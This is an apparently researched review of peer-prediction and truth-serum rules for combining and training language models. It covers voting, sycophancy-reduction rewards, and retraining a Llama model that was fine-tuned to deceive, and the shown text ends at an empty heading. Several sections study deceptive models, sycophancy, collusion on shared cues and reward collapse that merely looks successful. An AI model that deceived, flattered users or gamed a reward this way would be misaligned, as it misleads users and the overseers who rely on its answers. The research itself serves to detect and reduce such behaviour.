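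Shared facts and misconceptions don't fully explain the overlap. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. The measure corrects for each model's overall preference for certain letters, so something in the individual strings must have led both models to the same choice. Rules that reward shared information would also reward this kind of agreement, as they do when respondents follow the word count.

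*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate overall. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, though with 15 models some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses.

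### Weighting models by how they agree

*Beyond Majority Voting* improves on the vote by giving some models more weight than others. The first of its two algorithms, Optimal Weight, uses each model's accuracy. With K possible answers, the weight is:

weight = log((K − 1) × accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

On two-choice questions, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% model outvotes five 60% models that disagree with it. If the models' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, no other rule based on the same answers and accuracies is right more often.

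Measuring accuracy normally requires labels, but the paper estimates the models' accuracies from how often pairs of them agree across a whole set of questions. Two good models usually agree, while a model that guesses agrees with the others only by chance.

The second algorithm, inverse surprising popularity, also uses agreement between models. In the paper's version of the surprisingly popular rule, the forecast is calculated rather than stated by the models. It is how often model A gives a certain answer when model B gives the answer it gave on this question. The inverse version instead uses how often A gives that answer when B gives one of the answers it did *not* give on this question. It then chooses the answer whose votes most exceed this altered forecast.

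With two possible answers and randomly shuffled labels, the algebra reduces both rules to weighted votes. If c is a model's average rate of agreement with the others:

weight under the surprisingly popular rule = 1 − c

weight under the inverse rule = c

The first rule gives more weight to models that often disagree with the rest, which are usually the worse ones. The inverse rule gives more weight to models that agree more. Suppose seven models are always right and eight just guess. Each of the seven agrees with the others about 71% of the time, and each guesser 50% of the time. If all eight guessers give the same wrong answer, they win a majority vote 8 to 7 but lose 5 to 4 under the inverse rule.

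The inverse rule is very different from the reversed rule that scored 80%, despite the similar names. If every model answers "yes", the inverse rule chooses "yes", while the reversed rule chooses "no", which no model gave as an answer.

*Beyond Majority Voting* proves that the inverse rule gives the right answer a larger average lead than majority vote does. The proof assumes independent errors and models that are no worse than guessing, and a larger average lead doesn't guarantee more right answers. The main experiment combined GPT-4o with three smaller models on preferences between two responses (UltraFeedback), four-option exam questions (MMLU) and predictions of which women would drop out of a maternal health programme (ARMMAN):

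| Data set | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains are small but consistent. Across 16 combinations of models on each data set, one version of Optimal Weight beat majority vote in 98% of cases, and the gains were often larger when the models were weaker. On MMLU, the best single model did better than any combination in the table, but a developer without labels wouldn't know which model that was.

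These gains may rarely involve a correct minority. With four models and two possible answers, the right answer can lose the vote only 3-1 or 4-0. Under the paper's assumptions, the inverse rule gives every vote a weight between 0.5 and 1, so three votes always beat one. The rule can therefore differ from majority vote only in how it breaks 2-2 ties.

The paper also tested MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, so the right answer could at best tie. Majority vote was right on 17.2% of them, the inverse rule on 18.7% and Optimal Weight on 24.8%. Better tie-breaking could account for much of this improvement, although Optimal Weight can also give one strong model more weight than two weak ones combined.

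### Using the reasoning of one model's samples

A small gain is possible with a single model if the rule uses more than the final answers. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 samples from Qwen3-1.7B for each of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. They divided each question's samples into 16 groups of eight and took each group's most frequent answer as its vote.

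A group keeps more of its vote if its eight samples agree. It passes the rest to other groups, in proportion to how similar their written reasoning is to its own. A second model measures this similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers. Groups that receive votes keep part and pass on the rest, until every vote has settled on an answer.

Accuracy rose from 40.7% under majority vote to 42.2%. At least one group chose the right answer on 44.7% of questions, so no way of combining the 16 votes could have scored higher. On questions without a large majority, the method corrected 366 wrong results and made 185 right ones wrong.

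On one philosophy question, ten groups chose the wrong answer and six the right one. The six had reached their answer by similar reasoning, while the ten had reached theirs in unrelated ways, and many of their votes ended up with the minority. Sakai and colleagues derive a condition for when this happens. Let r be the share of a side's votes that it passes on divided by the share it keeps, and let λ be the fraction of the passed votes that goes to the other side. The minority wins when:

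number of groups × (majority's r × majority's λ − minority's r × minority's λ) > majority's lead

For the philosophy question, this gives 16 × (2.49 × 0.534 − 2.06 × 0.481) ≈ 5.4, which is more than the lead of 4. Across the questions without a large majority, the condition predicted the winner 96.5% of the time.

The condition doesn't determine which side is right. On an engineering question where the two leading answers tied with seven groups each, the groups with the wrong answer were more consistent, and the method chose that answer. If most samples follow the same tempting shortcut, as they might in the lily puzzle, their reasoning will also be similar and the method will strengthen the mistake. Sakai and colleagues tried and failed to detect such questions without labels. Asking the model whether its own answers were true didn't help either, because it rated right answers no higher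 than wrong ones.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Agreement across questions helps when voters differ in ability, because it shows which of them to trust, but samples from one policy all have the same expected accuracy. *Beyond Majority Voting* proves that majority vote is the best rule for equally accurate voters, and applies this to repeated samples from one model. The proof again assumes independent errors, which is doubtful when a question misleads all the samples in the same way. Even if the errors are independent, the majority can be wrong on a particular question, but the answers alone give no reason to overrule it.

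Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan try to relax the independence assumption in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. They estimate how several models' judgments depend on one another, because two models that nearly always agree provide little more evidence than one. Their method also requires different models and many questions.

Stated predictions could in principle expose a popular mistake on a single question, with no record of past answers. This makes them appealing for training, where a GRPO group usually comes from one policy and each sample is rewarded immediately. But a prediction can help only if it contains information that the vote doesn't. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues collected predictions with separate prompts, which remove the link between a sample's reasoning and its prediction, and found no reliable benefit. None of these experiments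 had the model work through a question, give its answer and then predict the other samples' answers in the same response.

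## What happens when the Bayesian truth serum is the training reward?

In August 2026, Mytsyk and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO, using the Bayesian truth serum as the reward. Each sampled response answered a question and predicted the other answers. The training made the model much less likely to change its answers to suit the user, and worked almost as well as training on gold labels. But these results are weaker evidence about whether the reward can recover correct minority answers, because plain agreement between samples could explain much of the improvement.

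### How the training works

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer a user seems to want instead of the one its knowledge supports. To measure it, the researchers had ChatGPT draft 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a user's claim that points to the wrong answer. They checked the questions, then used 800 for training, 100 for deciding when to stop training and 100 for testing. The main model was SmolLM3-3B, which has 3 billion parameters.

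For each training question:

1. The model reads the user's claim and the question, and produces 64 samples. Each sample reasons, answers "true" or "false", and predicts what percentage of people will say "true".
2. A program compares the 64 answers with the 64 predictions and gives each sample its information score plus its prediction score. Samples that it can't read get −2.
3. GRPO makes the samples with above-average scores more likely.

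One question asks whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, after the user has wrongly said that it is Erdenet. In three responses sampled during training, the model names Ulaanbaatar as the capital in its reasoning but answers "false". It predicts that 95%, 50% and 95% of people will say "true".

Suppose the whole group predicted like this and 40 of the 64 samples answered "false". The geometric mean of the predictions would be 77% for "true" and 11% for "false". The information score would be log(0.625/0.108) ≈ +1.76 for "false" and log(0.375/0.767) ≈ −0.72 for "true", so training would favour "false", the sycophantic answer.

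The prediction score is meant to correct this by gradually improving the predictions. If every sample predicted 30% for "true" and the answers stayed the same, "true" would earn +0.22 and "false" −0.11.

Mytsyk and colleagues therefore expected sycophancy to rise at first and then fall, and it did in four of their five runs with some form of the serum. In a run that gave double weight to the information score, the share of answers that changed under pressure rose from 24% to 31% and then fell to 7%. But that share also rose, from 18% to 22%, in a run that rewarded only predictions, which had no information score to favour the sycophantic answer. The early rise may therefore have another cause, or be due to chance.

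### What the theorems prove

The researchers treat the model's belief about a question as a fixed probability for each answer, and an honest sample as one random draw from that belief. A sycophantic sample gives the user's answer regardless of the draw. They also keep the serum's usual assumptions of a common prior and stochastic relevance, and prove three theorems from this setup.

**If the two scores have equal weight, a sample maximizes its expected reward by predicting the shares it really expects.** This holds for groups of any size. A sample's own answer slightly raises that answer's actual share, which is a reason to predict a little more for it. But a higher prediction also slightly raises the group's mean prediction for that answer, which lowers the sample's information score and is a reason to predict a little less. With equal weights, the two effects cancel exactly.

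In a very large group, sycophantic answers earn less on average than honest ones, whether the other samples are all honest or some are sycophantic too. In a mixed group, this holds only if the predictions account for the sycophancy. If they describe an honest group instead, the user's answer will be more common than predicted and will earn a high score.

The average is over many questions, and on a single question the sycophantic answer can earn more. Suppose every sample predicts about 50% for each answer. If the model believes the user's answer is 90% likely to be right, always giving that answer earns an information score of +0.59, while honest samples average +0.37. If the model believes it is only 10% likely, giving it earns −1.61, while honest samples average +0.37. Sycophancy therefore earns less overall if both kinds of question are equally common. But if every prediction stays at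 50%, the majority answer earns the higher score on both questions.

In a very large group, samples that all follow the same rule for turning beliefs into answers can't earn a higher average information score than they would by answering honestly. Always giving the same answer earns zero. Consistently swapping "true" and "false" earns as much as honesty, but the researchers argue that a model would have to pass through lower-scoring mixtures of honest and swapped answers during training to get there.

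The second and third theorems assume that the group size goes to infinity, and the researchers treat 64 samples as an approximation. The theorems compare rewards, but they don't prove that GRPO will make the model less sycophantic. Feng and colleagues proved that learners settle on either honesty or a swap, but for a different reward rule and learning method.

### How well it worked

Mytsyk and colleagues asked each test question with and without the user's claim. After training, the share of answers that differed between the two versions fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% with the claim and fell from 97% to 95% without it. In these tests, the model was prompted only for an answer. When it was also prompted for a prediction, as in training, the share of answers that differed fell from 26% to 7%.

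The table compares the result with four methods that use gold labels:

| Method | Changed answers after training | Gain in accuracy under pressure | Training compute (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | 4% | 13 points | 9.4 |
| GRPO with a gold reward | 5% | 17 points | 6.9 |
| Fine-tuning on invented user opinions | 1% | 22 points | 0.11 |
| Tuning only the parts linked to sycophancy | 3% | 19 points | 0.11 |
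| SMART, which searches for good reasoning | 17% | 0 points | At least 1.1 |

The serum needed about 80 times as much compute as the two methods that used the least. GRPO, which generates 64 samples per question, accounts for most of this, since the gold reward also needed a lot of compute. The researchers didn't test fewer samples per question.

Results on four other models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, were mixed. The last column comes from a separate training run for each model on five-turn conversations in which the user keeps objecting:

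| Model | Change in share of changed answers, answer-only prompt | Same, training prompt | Extra turns before giving in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | −19 points | −19 points | +0.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | −9 points | −12 points | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1 point | −9 points | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2 points | −3 points | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +3 points | −1 point | +0.6 |

Qwen3-4B had little room to improve with the answer-only prompt, because before training it changed only 10% of its answers. The conversation results partly reflect better formatting. An unreadable reply counts as giving in, and SmolLM3 went from 50 conversations with a formatting failure to 20, out of 200.

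Every run used a single random seed, and the test had 100 questions, so a difference of one or two points is one or two answers. The drop from 23% to 4% is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test questions, but training again with a different seed could still give a different result.

Some of what the test counts as sycophancy may be confusion. In the three Mongolia samples and another about prenatal vitamins, the model correctly rejects the user's claim in its reasoning and then answers "false". Its answer seems to be about the claim rather than the question. Many kinds of reward might fix a mistake like this, because the model has already worked out the right answer.

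### Why the information score needs the prediction score

To find out which part of the serum mattered, Mytsyk and colleagues trained SmolLM3 again with different weights:

| Reward | Change in share of changed answers | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores, equal weight | −19 points | +13 points |
| Both, prediction score doubled | −21 points | +16 points |
| Both, information score doubled | −14 points | +12 points |
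| Prediction score only | −14 points | +11 points |
| Information score only | +24 points | −29 points |
| Gold reward | −18 points | +17 points |

When the information score was the only reward, the model became more sycophantic and then collapsed. Under the training prompt it ended up giving the same answer to every question, so its accuracy was about 50%. It also never changed an answer under pressure, so a developer who measured only that would have thought the training had succeeded.

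Under this formula, two samples with the same answer always get the same information score, whatever they predicted. GRPO therefore doesn't directly reinforce the better prediction, and predictions go uncorrected. Suppose all the samples keep predicting 70% for "true". If more than 70% of them answer "true", that answer scores higher and becomes more common, and if fewer than 70% do, "false" scores higher and becomes more common. Like majority vote, this can lock in an early winner, but the tipping point is the predicted share instead of 50%.

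Adding the prediction score means the tipping point can move as the group's answers change. Neither answer has an advantage if the predictions catch up with the answers, but if they lag behind, the answer whose share is growing stays more common than predicted and keeps getting a higher reward.

Training with the full reward can collapse too. Phi-3-mini began giving the same answer every time late in its training on the true-or-false questions. The researchers chose an earlier version by hand, using its accuracy on questions with known answers, so the result wasn't completely label-free.

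A group from another run shows how heavily the serum can penalize a lone dissenter. Of its 64 samples, 62 answered "false", one answered "true" and one was unreadable. Two of the samples that answered "false" predicted that 57% and 60% of answers would be "true". If the rest predicted about the same, "false" had an information score of +0.86 and "true" had −3.61. "False" was the right answer here, but the lone "true" would have got the same score if it had been right.

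### Why might predictions be enough?

The prediction score's success when used alone is harder to explain, because its formula uses the sample's own answer only as one of the 64 that determine the group's shares. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest two reasons but do not test either.

One possible explanation is that the prompt caused the improvement. It tells the model that it will earn a reward if its answer is more common than expected, even in the run where this wasn't true.

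The other is that samples in the majority may also make better predictions. A sample that answers "true" will often predict a high share for "true". If most of the group answers "true", that prediction is more accurate and earns a higher reward, so GRPO also makes the answer "true" more likely. In that case, the prediction score acts as an indirect majority vote. That would help on this test because the model was usually right even under pressure, but it would work against correct minority answers.

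### Four payment rules compared

The researchers also trained SmolLM3 with the peer truth serum and with two forms of the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum. The peer truth serum gives larger rewards for matches on rarer answers and requires no predictions. The randomised form of the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum fixes a group's total reward, so the group can't increase it by coordinating.

| Reward | Change in share of changed answers | Change in accuracy under pressure |
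|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | −19 points | +13 points |
| Peer truth serum | −15 points | +14 points |
| Robust serum | +11 points | −13 points |
| Robust serum, randomised | 0 points | −5 points |

Incentive theory would suggest the reverse, since the robust serum has the strongest guarantee of honesty. The researchers conjecture that a reward reduces sycophancy if it gives a bonus for rarer answers, as the two successful rules do. They add that noise could also explain the failures, because the robust serum scores each sample using only two others.

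The formulas fit the noise explanation better, with one correction. The robust serum also favours surprisingly popular answers on average. If the reference sample predicts a share y for "true", and the actual share is x, then:

average advantage of "true" over "false" = 4 × (the smaller of y and 1 − y) × (x − y)

But this advantage is often tiny. If everyone in a group predicts that 90% will answer "true" but only 60% do, "false" scores 0.12 more than "true" on average under the robust serum. A sample's total score varies by much more than that, 1.4 to 1.8 points, depending on which answer its single peer gave. Under the original serum, "false" scores 1.79 more, and every sample that answers "false" gets the same information score.

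The peer truth serum also relies on a single peer, and it worked, so relying on one peer is not enough to ruin a reward. The deciding factor is probably the size of the difference between the two answers compared with the noise, and that difference could be large under the peer truth serum.

### What the peer truth serum rewarded

The researchers kept a separate R, the peer truth serum's public distribution of earlier answers, for each question. They started each R at 50% for each answer and updated it only after scoring a group, so they scored every group in the first pass through the 800 questions with R at 50/50.

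During the first pass, the shares in R were equal, so the rule was output agreement, a noisier version of the majority-vote reward with no extra reward for rare answers. The share of changed answers still fell at every check during that pass, and a fifth of the way into the second pass it was 7%, down from 22% at the first check. Five sixths of the training up to that point had rewarded only agreement, which is strong evidence that the extra reward for rare answers did not drive the improvement.

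From the second pass onwards, R contained the group's earlier answers. Apart from a constant, an answer's expected payment is:

expected payment = current share / R

If the shares haven't changed since the last pass, R is close to the current shares and every answer earns about 1, so answers earn different rewards only when the shares change.

Suppose R is 80% for a wrong answer and 20% for the right one, and training on other questions has since moved the shares to 70% and 30%. The wrong answer now gets a reward of 0.7/0.8 ≈ 0.88 and the right one gets 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The right answer gets the higher reward while it is still in the minority, whereas majority vote would reward the wrong one. But a wrong answer that grew from 20% to 30% would also get 1.5. The rule speeds up whatever change is already under way, so it helps only if the rest of the training is moving the model towards correct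 answers.

The Bayesian truth serum behaves in a similar way when predictions lag behind the answers. Here, the outdated predictions play the part of R.

### Can this rescue a correct minority answer?

Mytsyk and colleagues say their results don't show that the reward makes a model correct. They expect the reward to preserve the model's belief even when that belief is wrong.

Suppose the model believes the answer to the lily puzzle is 24 with 60% probability and 47, the right answer, with 40% probability. Under the theorems, samples that match these proportions are honest, and departing from them to please a user lowers the expected reward. The theorems are no reason to expect the model to move from 24 to 47.

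The wording of the prompt could help 47 in practice, because the model has to predict what people will say rather than what its other samples will say. A model might predict that 80% of people will answer 24 when only 60% of its own samples do. The information score would then be log(0.6/0.8) ≈ −0.29 for 24 and log(0.4/0.2) ≈ +0.69 for 47. This works as long as the model makes a popular mistake less often than it thinks people do. But the researchers scored the predictions against the group's shares, so training also teaches the model to predict its own samples instead of people. As it gets better at this, 47 loses its advantage.

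The true-or-false questions provide only indirect evidence about whether the serum rewards correct minority answers. Without the user's claim, the model was right 97% of the time, so there were few false beliefs for the serum to preserve. With the claim, it was wrong on 20% of the test questions. If the training questions were similar, the right answer was probably in the minority in a fair number of groups. But the serum may not have given the right answer a higher reward in those groups. Training on the other questions could have corrected the model's errors, as Wilson and colleagues found with majority vote. A direct test would check which answer received the higher reward in groups where the right answer was in the minority.

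The most important missing comparison is with a majority-vote reward, which Mytsyk and colleagues leave for future work. The first pass of the peer truth serum suggests that a majority-vote reward might do well. *What Does "True Minus Random" Estimate?* (Gao, 2026) explains why such a control matters. Training can improve a model just by making its most common answer more frequent, and a comparison between gold and random rewards mixes this effect with the benefit of a better reward. Similarly, without a majority-vote run, we can't tell how much of the improvement here came from the serum's treatment of surprise and how much came from agreement.

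Nobody appears to have published a second experiment that uses the Bayesian truth serum or the surprisingly popular rule as a training reward. An earlier study, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), trained models with a different peer-prediction rule. Liu used the serum in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, but only to combine the votes of four models on 871 code-review questions. Every version was about one point less accurate than majority vote but gave a better estimate of how likely its answers were to be right. Liu attributes the lower accuracy partly to the models' shared training data, which makes their errors less independent. Samples from a single policy have even more in common than the four models do.

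## What happens when a model is paid for helping to predict other models?

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen rewarded a model's answer for how much it helped a second model predict what others had written. This reward restored most of the accuracy a model had lost when they trained it to deceive. In principle it can also favour a correct minority answer, but their experiments barely tested this. Two other methods, Peer Elicitation Games and Peer-Predictive Self-Training, also score models against one another, but neither reliably protects a correct answer that most models reject.

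### Source, target and expert

The rule comes from Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*. Suppose three people grade an essay:

1. One of them, the expert, predicts the grade that another, the target, has given.
2. The expert sees the grade from the third person, the source, and predicts the target's grade again.
3. The expert earns more for accurate predictions, and the source earns more if the second prediction is accurate.

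The other two graders don't know which of them is the source, so both have a reason to report honestly. Lehmann finds most payment rules too complex for people but calls this one intuitive.

In the version that Qiu and colleagues use, the participants are language models and the expert is another, often much smaller, model. The source's score is:

score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

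Both probabilities come from the expert. All the participants take turns as source and target, and each one's scores as a source add up.

In the yes-or-no example, an expert who knew the table would make the same forecasts as the original peer-prediction method. If the source and the target both say "yes", the source gets a reward of log(0.83/0.6) ≈ +0.33. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the source's answer, so the correct minority still scores slightly higher than the majority on the test question, by the same margin as before. But the designer no longer has to know how answers are related, because the expert supplies the forecasts.

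This rule works with a single question, unlike the rules that compare many questions. Schoenebeck and Yu also describe a second version that rewards the target when the source's report makes the target's answer look more likely. They show that the Bayesian truth serum is a special case of this second version, in which the actual share of the group giving each answer serves as the improved prediction.

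### When a correct minority answer earns more

Slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* explain the idea with a puzzle. How many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The right answer is 4, because going around the larger circle adds a turn, but the obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii. The puzzle appeared on the SAT, a US college admissions test, in 1982, and the person who set it got it wrong. As with Harrisburg, people who know the right answer can guess the popular mistake, but those who make it don't expect others to answer 4.

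A source can pass this knowledge on to the expert by writing it down. Suppose 60% of the group answer 3 and 40% answer 4, and the expert has to predict only the target's final number. Before it sees a source, the expert gives 3 a 50% chance and 4 a 20% chance. With invented figures for its later forecasts, the scores are:

| Source's answer | Forecast for 3 | Forecast for 4 | Score if target says 3 | Score if target says 4 | Average |
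|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 5% | +0.47 | −1.39 | −0.27 |
| 4, explaining why 3 is tempting | 50% | 45% | 0 | +0.81 | +0.32 |
| 4, with no explanation | 5% | 80% | −2.30 | +1.39 | −0.83 |

An answer of 4 scores highest when it comes with an explanation, because the expert is then prepared for both answers. Without an explanation it scores lowest, because the expert then expects another 4.

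If every target says 3, even the explained 4 earns 0, while a source who says 3 earns +0.47. With these forecasts, the explained 4 earns more than a 3 only if at least 18% of the targets also say 4. The slides acknowledge that, in the extreme case, a participant who knows something nobody else knows has no incentive to report it. They suggest making the group large and diverse, so that no participant can be sure of being the only one who knows something, but call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

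The reward also depends on the explanation rather than the numerical answer. Suppose a source writes "3, though some people will add a turn and say 4", and the expert then forecasts 55% for 3 and 40% for 4. This wrong answer gets an average reward of +0.33, about the same as the explained 4.

In the experiments, the expert had to predict the target's whole text instead of just a number, which weakens the argument further. By Bayes' rule, for any two texts A and B:

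P(B | A) / P(B) = P(A | B) / P(A)

If A makes B twice as likely, B also makes A twice as likely, so an ideal expert would give both the same score for predicting each other, even if one is far more informative. A correct answer can then score higher than the other only through its scores with the rest of the group.

For instance, suppose that seeing a 3 doesn't change the expert's prediction of an explained 4, or vice versa. A 3 then scores 0.47 against each of the 60% of peers who also say 3, and 0.28 on average across all peers. To match that average when only 40% of peers give the same answer, an explained 4 must roughly double the probability the expert gives to another explained 4. Doubling is easier when the expert initially thought the answer unlikely, so in this respect the rule resembles the peer truth serum.

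### What the theorems leave out

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems. The first assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related. By this theorem, honest answers and forecasts are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. As with mutual information, the proof relies on the fact that garbling an answer can't make it more informative.

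The proof of the second claim covers only the participants. Experts get the highest reward when all the participants write the same thing, because their forecasts are then perfect. Schoenebeck and Yu prevent this from raising the group's total reward by subtracting three times the expert's first score from the source's reward. The total is then twice the improvement in the forecast, which is zero if everyone gives the same answer. Qiu and colleagues subtract the first score only once, which they say makes the scores more stable but gives up the guarantee about the total.

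The second theorem allows beliefs to differ, as long as everyone's come from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that no one can expect to gain more than a small amount ε by lying. The theorem requires the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least:

16 × (I + L) / ε × log((I + L) / ε + K / δ)

Here I limits how strongly one answer can predict another, L limits how much beliefs differ, K is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I = L = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 5% and four possible answers, the guarantee requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. If an answer can be any text of up to 1,024 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem doesn't cover the training experiment, which used four participants and one expert.

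The paper acknowledges that neither theorem covers collusion. Participants who all swap their answers in the same way still earn as much as honest ones, and the proofs don't cover participants who coordinate on a shared cue such as the word count. The theorems also concern honesty rather than correctness, so a participant who mistakenly believes that the circle rotates three times does best to say so.

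### Retraining a model that had learned to deceive

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants and told one of them to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters and is about 60 times smaller than each participant. They gathered 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law, and rewrote the multiple-choice ones to require free-form answers.

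They first fine-tuned Llama on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To restore its accuracy, they scored several answers to each question and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They trained the model on 120,000 of these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

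To calculate a score, they showed the expert three earlier questions with the source's and the target's answers, followed by the new question and the source's answer to it. They then measured the probability the expert assigned to the text of the target's answer. For the comparison forecast, they left out everything the source had written.

The training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than asking SmolLM-135M, or even the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B, to grade the answers directly.

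This is little evidence that the method can recover correct minority answers, because three of the four participants were honest. A majority vote might have done as well, but the paper doesn't test one as a training reward. Qiu and colleagues object that voting can't evaluate free-form reasoning and needs a truthful majority. But they measured accuracy by checking final answers, so they could have taken a majority vote on those.

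They also note that the same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The reward may therefore be better at recovering answers a model has already learned than at correcting its genuine errors.

The length of the answers is another difficulty. They were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, and the researchers say the reasoning dominates the score because it makes up most of the text. Two solutions that differ only in the last step, where one goes wrong, could therefore get nearly the same score.

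The method also takes a lot of compute for large groups, since the expert has to make a forecast for every pair. A GRPO group of 64 samples would need about 4,000 forecasts per question. With just two participants and a 7B expert, scoring 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 GPU hours, about twice as long as direct grading.

### Why a weaker expert can work better

Qiu and colleagues also used the score without training, to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. The score generally worked better when the expert was much smaller than the participants, even when the participants were over 100 times its size. Models that graded answers directly did worse than chance against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size.

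The researchers explain that a capable expert can predict the target's answer from the question alone, so the source makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer harms its forecast more. They found the same pattern in a group with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three families, and with a model that training on human feedback had taught to mislead people.

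But size doesn't explain all of the results. When the participants were an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5B expert from the same family, 77% with a 1.5B expert, 44% with a 3B expert and 74% with a 7B expert. An ideal expert would have given the two copies about the same score for predicting each other, so these results depend on how the experts' forecasts differ from an ideal expert's.

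For training, it matters more whether high scores go to correct answers. The researchers measured this for answers from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score perfectly tracked correctness, and 0 that it was unrelated:

| Scoring method | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction, by size of expert | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
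| Direct grading, by size of judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but that is only part of the explanation. If half the answers were right and a score with a bell-shaped distribution separated them perfectly from the wrong ones, the correlation would still be about 0.8.

With the 7B expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones, so training on these scores could make a model worse. The researchers suggest testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method still needs some labels.

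Averaging scores and accuracy over whole subjects gave much higher correlations in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but the correlation was only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. However, these figures compare models and subjects, and a strong model can earn a higher average score than a weak one even if the rule scores the popular mistake above the correct answer on questions most models get wrong.

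### When most of the group deceives

The test closest to the case of a correct minority answer used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, of which one, two or three were deceptive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, honest copies scored higher than deceptive ones when there was one deceiver, but lower when there were two or three.

SmolLM-360M, which is about 20 times smaller than Mistral-7B, did better. Honest copies scored higher than deceptive ones when one or two of the four copies were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The researchers also calculated how each copy's score would change if it alone switched between honesty and deception. By this measure, honesty scored higher overall, even with three deceptive copies.

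So the rule can favour a truthful minority, but a mistake that most models share is probably a harder case. Deceptive copies each have to make up a false answer, so three copies may give three different ones. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that honest models often make the same mistake. When most of the group shares a mistake, that mistake makes the others' answers easier to predict. Qiu and colleagues did not test a group in which most copies were honest and wrong in the same way.

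### Peer Elicitation Games

Peer Elicitation Games do without an expert by using Kong's determinant rule, which rewards two respondents for the information their answers share. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had Qwen2.5-7B answer multiple-choice questions. Three models of about the same size, including another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether each answer was correct:

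1. The judges give their verdicts on a batch of eight answers.
2. A program scores each pair of judges with the determinant rule. A judge's reward is the sum over its two peers.
3. The program adjusts each judge's probability of saying "correct" or "incorrect" in the direction that raises its reward.
4. After ten rounds, a majority vote of the judges decides.

The program adjusts only these probabilities and leaves the models' parameters alone, so the method involves no fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on two sets of school science questions (ARC), a broad exam benchmark (MMLU) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

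| Questions | Vote of the judges before | Best single judge before | Vote of the judges after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 84.2% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 70.7% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 50.8% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 9.2% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

Much of the gain came from weaker judges catching up with the strongest. On ARC-Challenge, two judges rose from 57% and 60% to 86%, while the judge that started strongest rose only from 83% to 85%. On MMLU, however, the final vote was eight points better than any judge had been alone. The GPQA result is still below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

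The last step is a majority vote, so an answer that most judges reject at that point always loses. But some verdicts change before then. Among the eight ARC-Challenge examples that Chen and colleagues show, the judges at first rejected two right answers, one of them unanimously, but accepted both by the end. They also rejected one wrong answer by two votes to one, then accepted it unanimously.

The final vote accepted all eight answers, six right and two wrong. Two of the three judges said "correct" every time, so every determinant is zero and these final verdicts would earn no reward under the method's rule. Eight examples are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that verdicts can become more accurate without becoming more informative.

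The theory again assumes similar questions and independent errors. Chen and colleagues justify the second assumption by running the judges separately, but models that run separately may still have learned the same mistakes. The proof that the judges converge on honesty also assumes they start close to it.

### Peer-Predictive Self-Training

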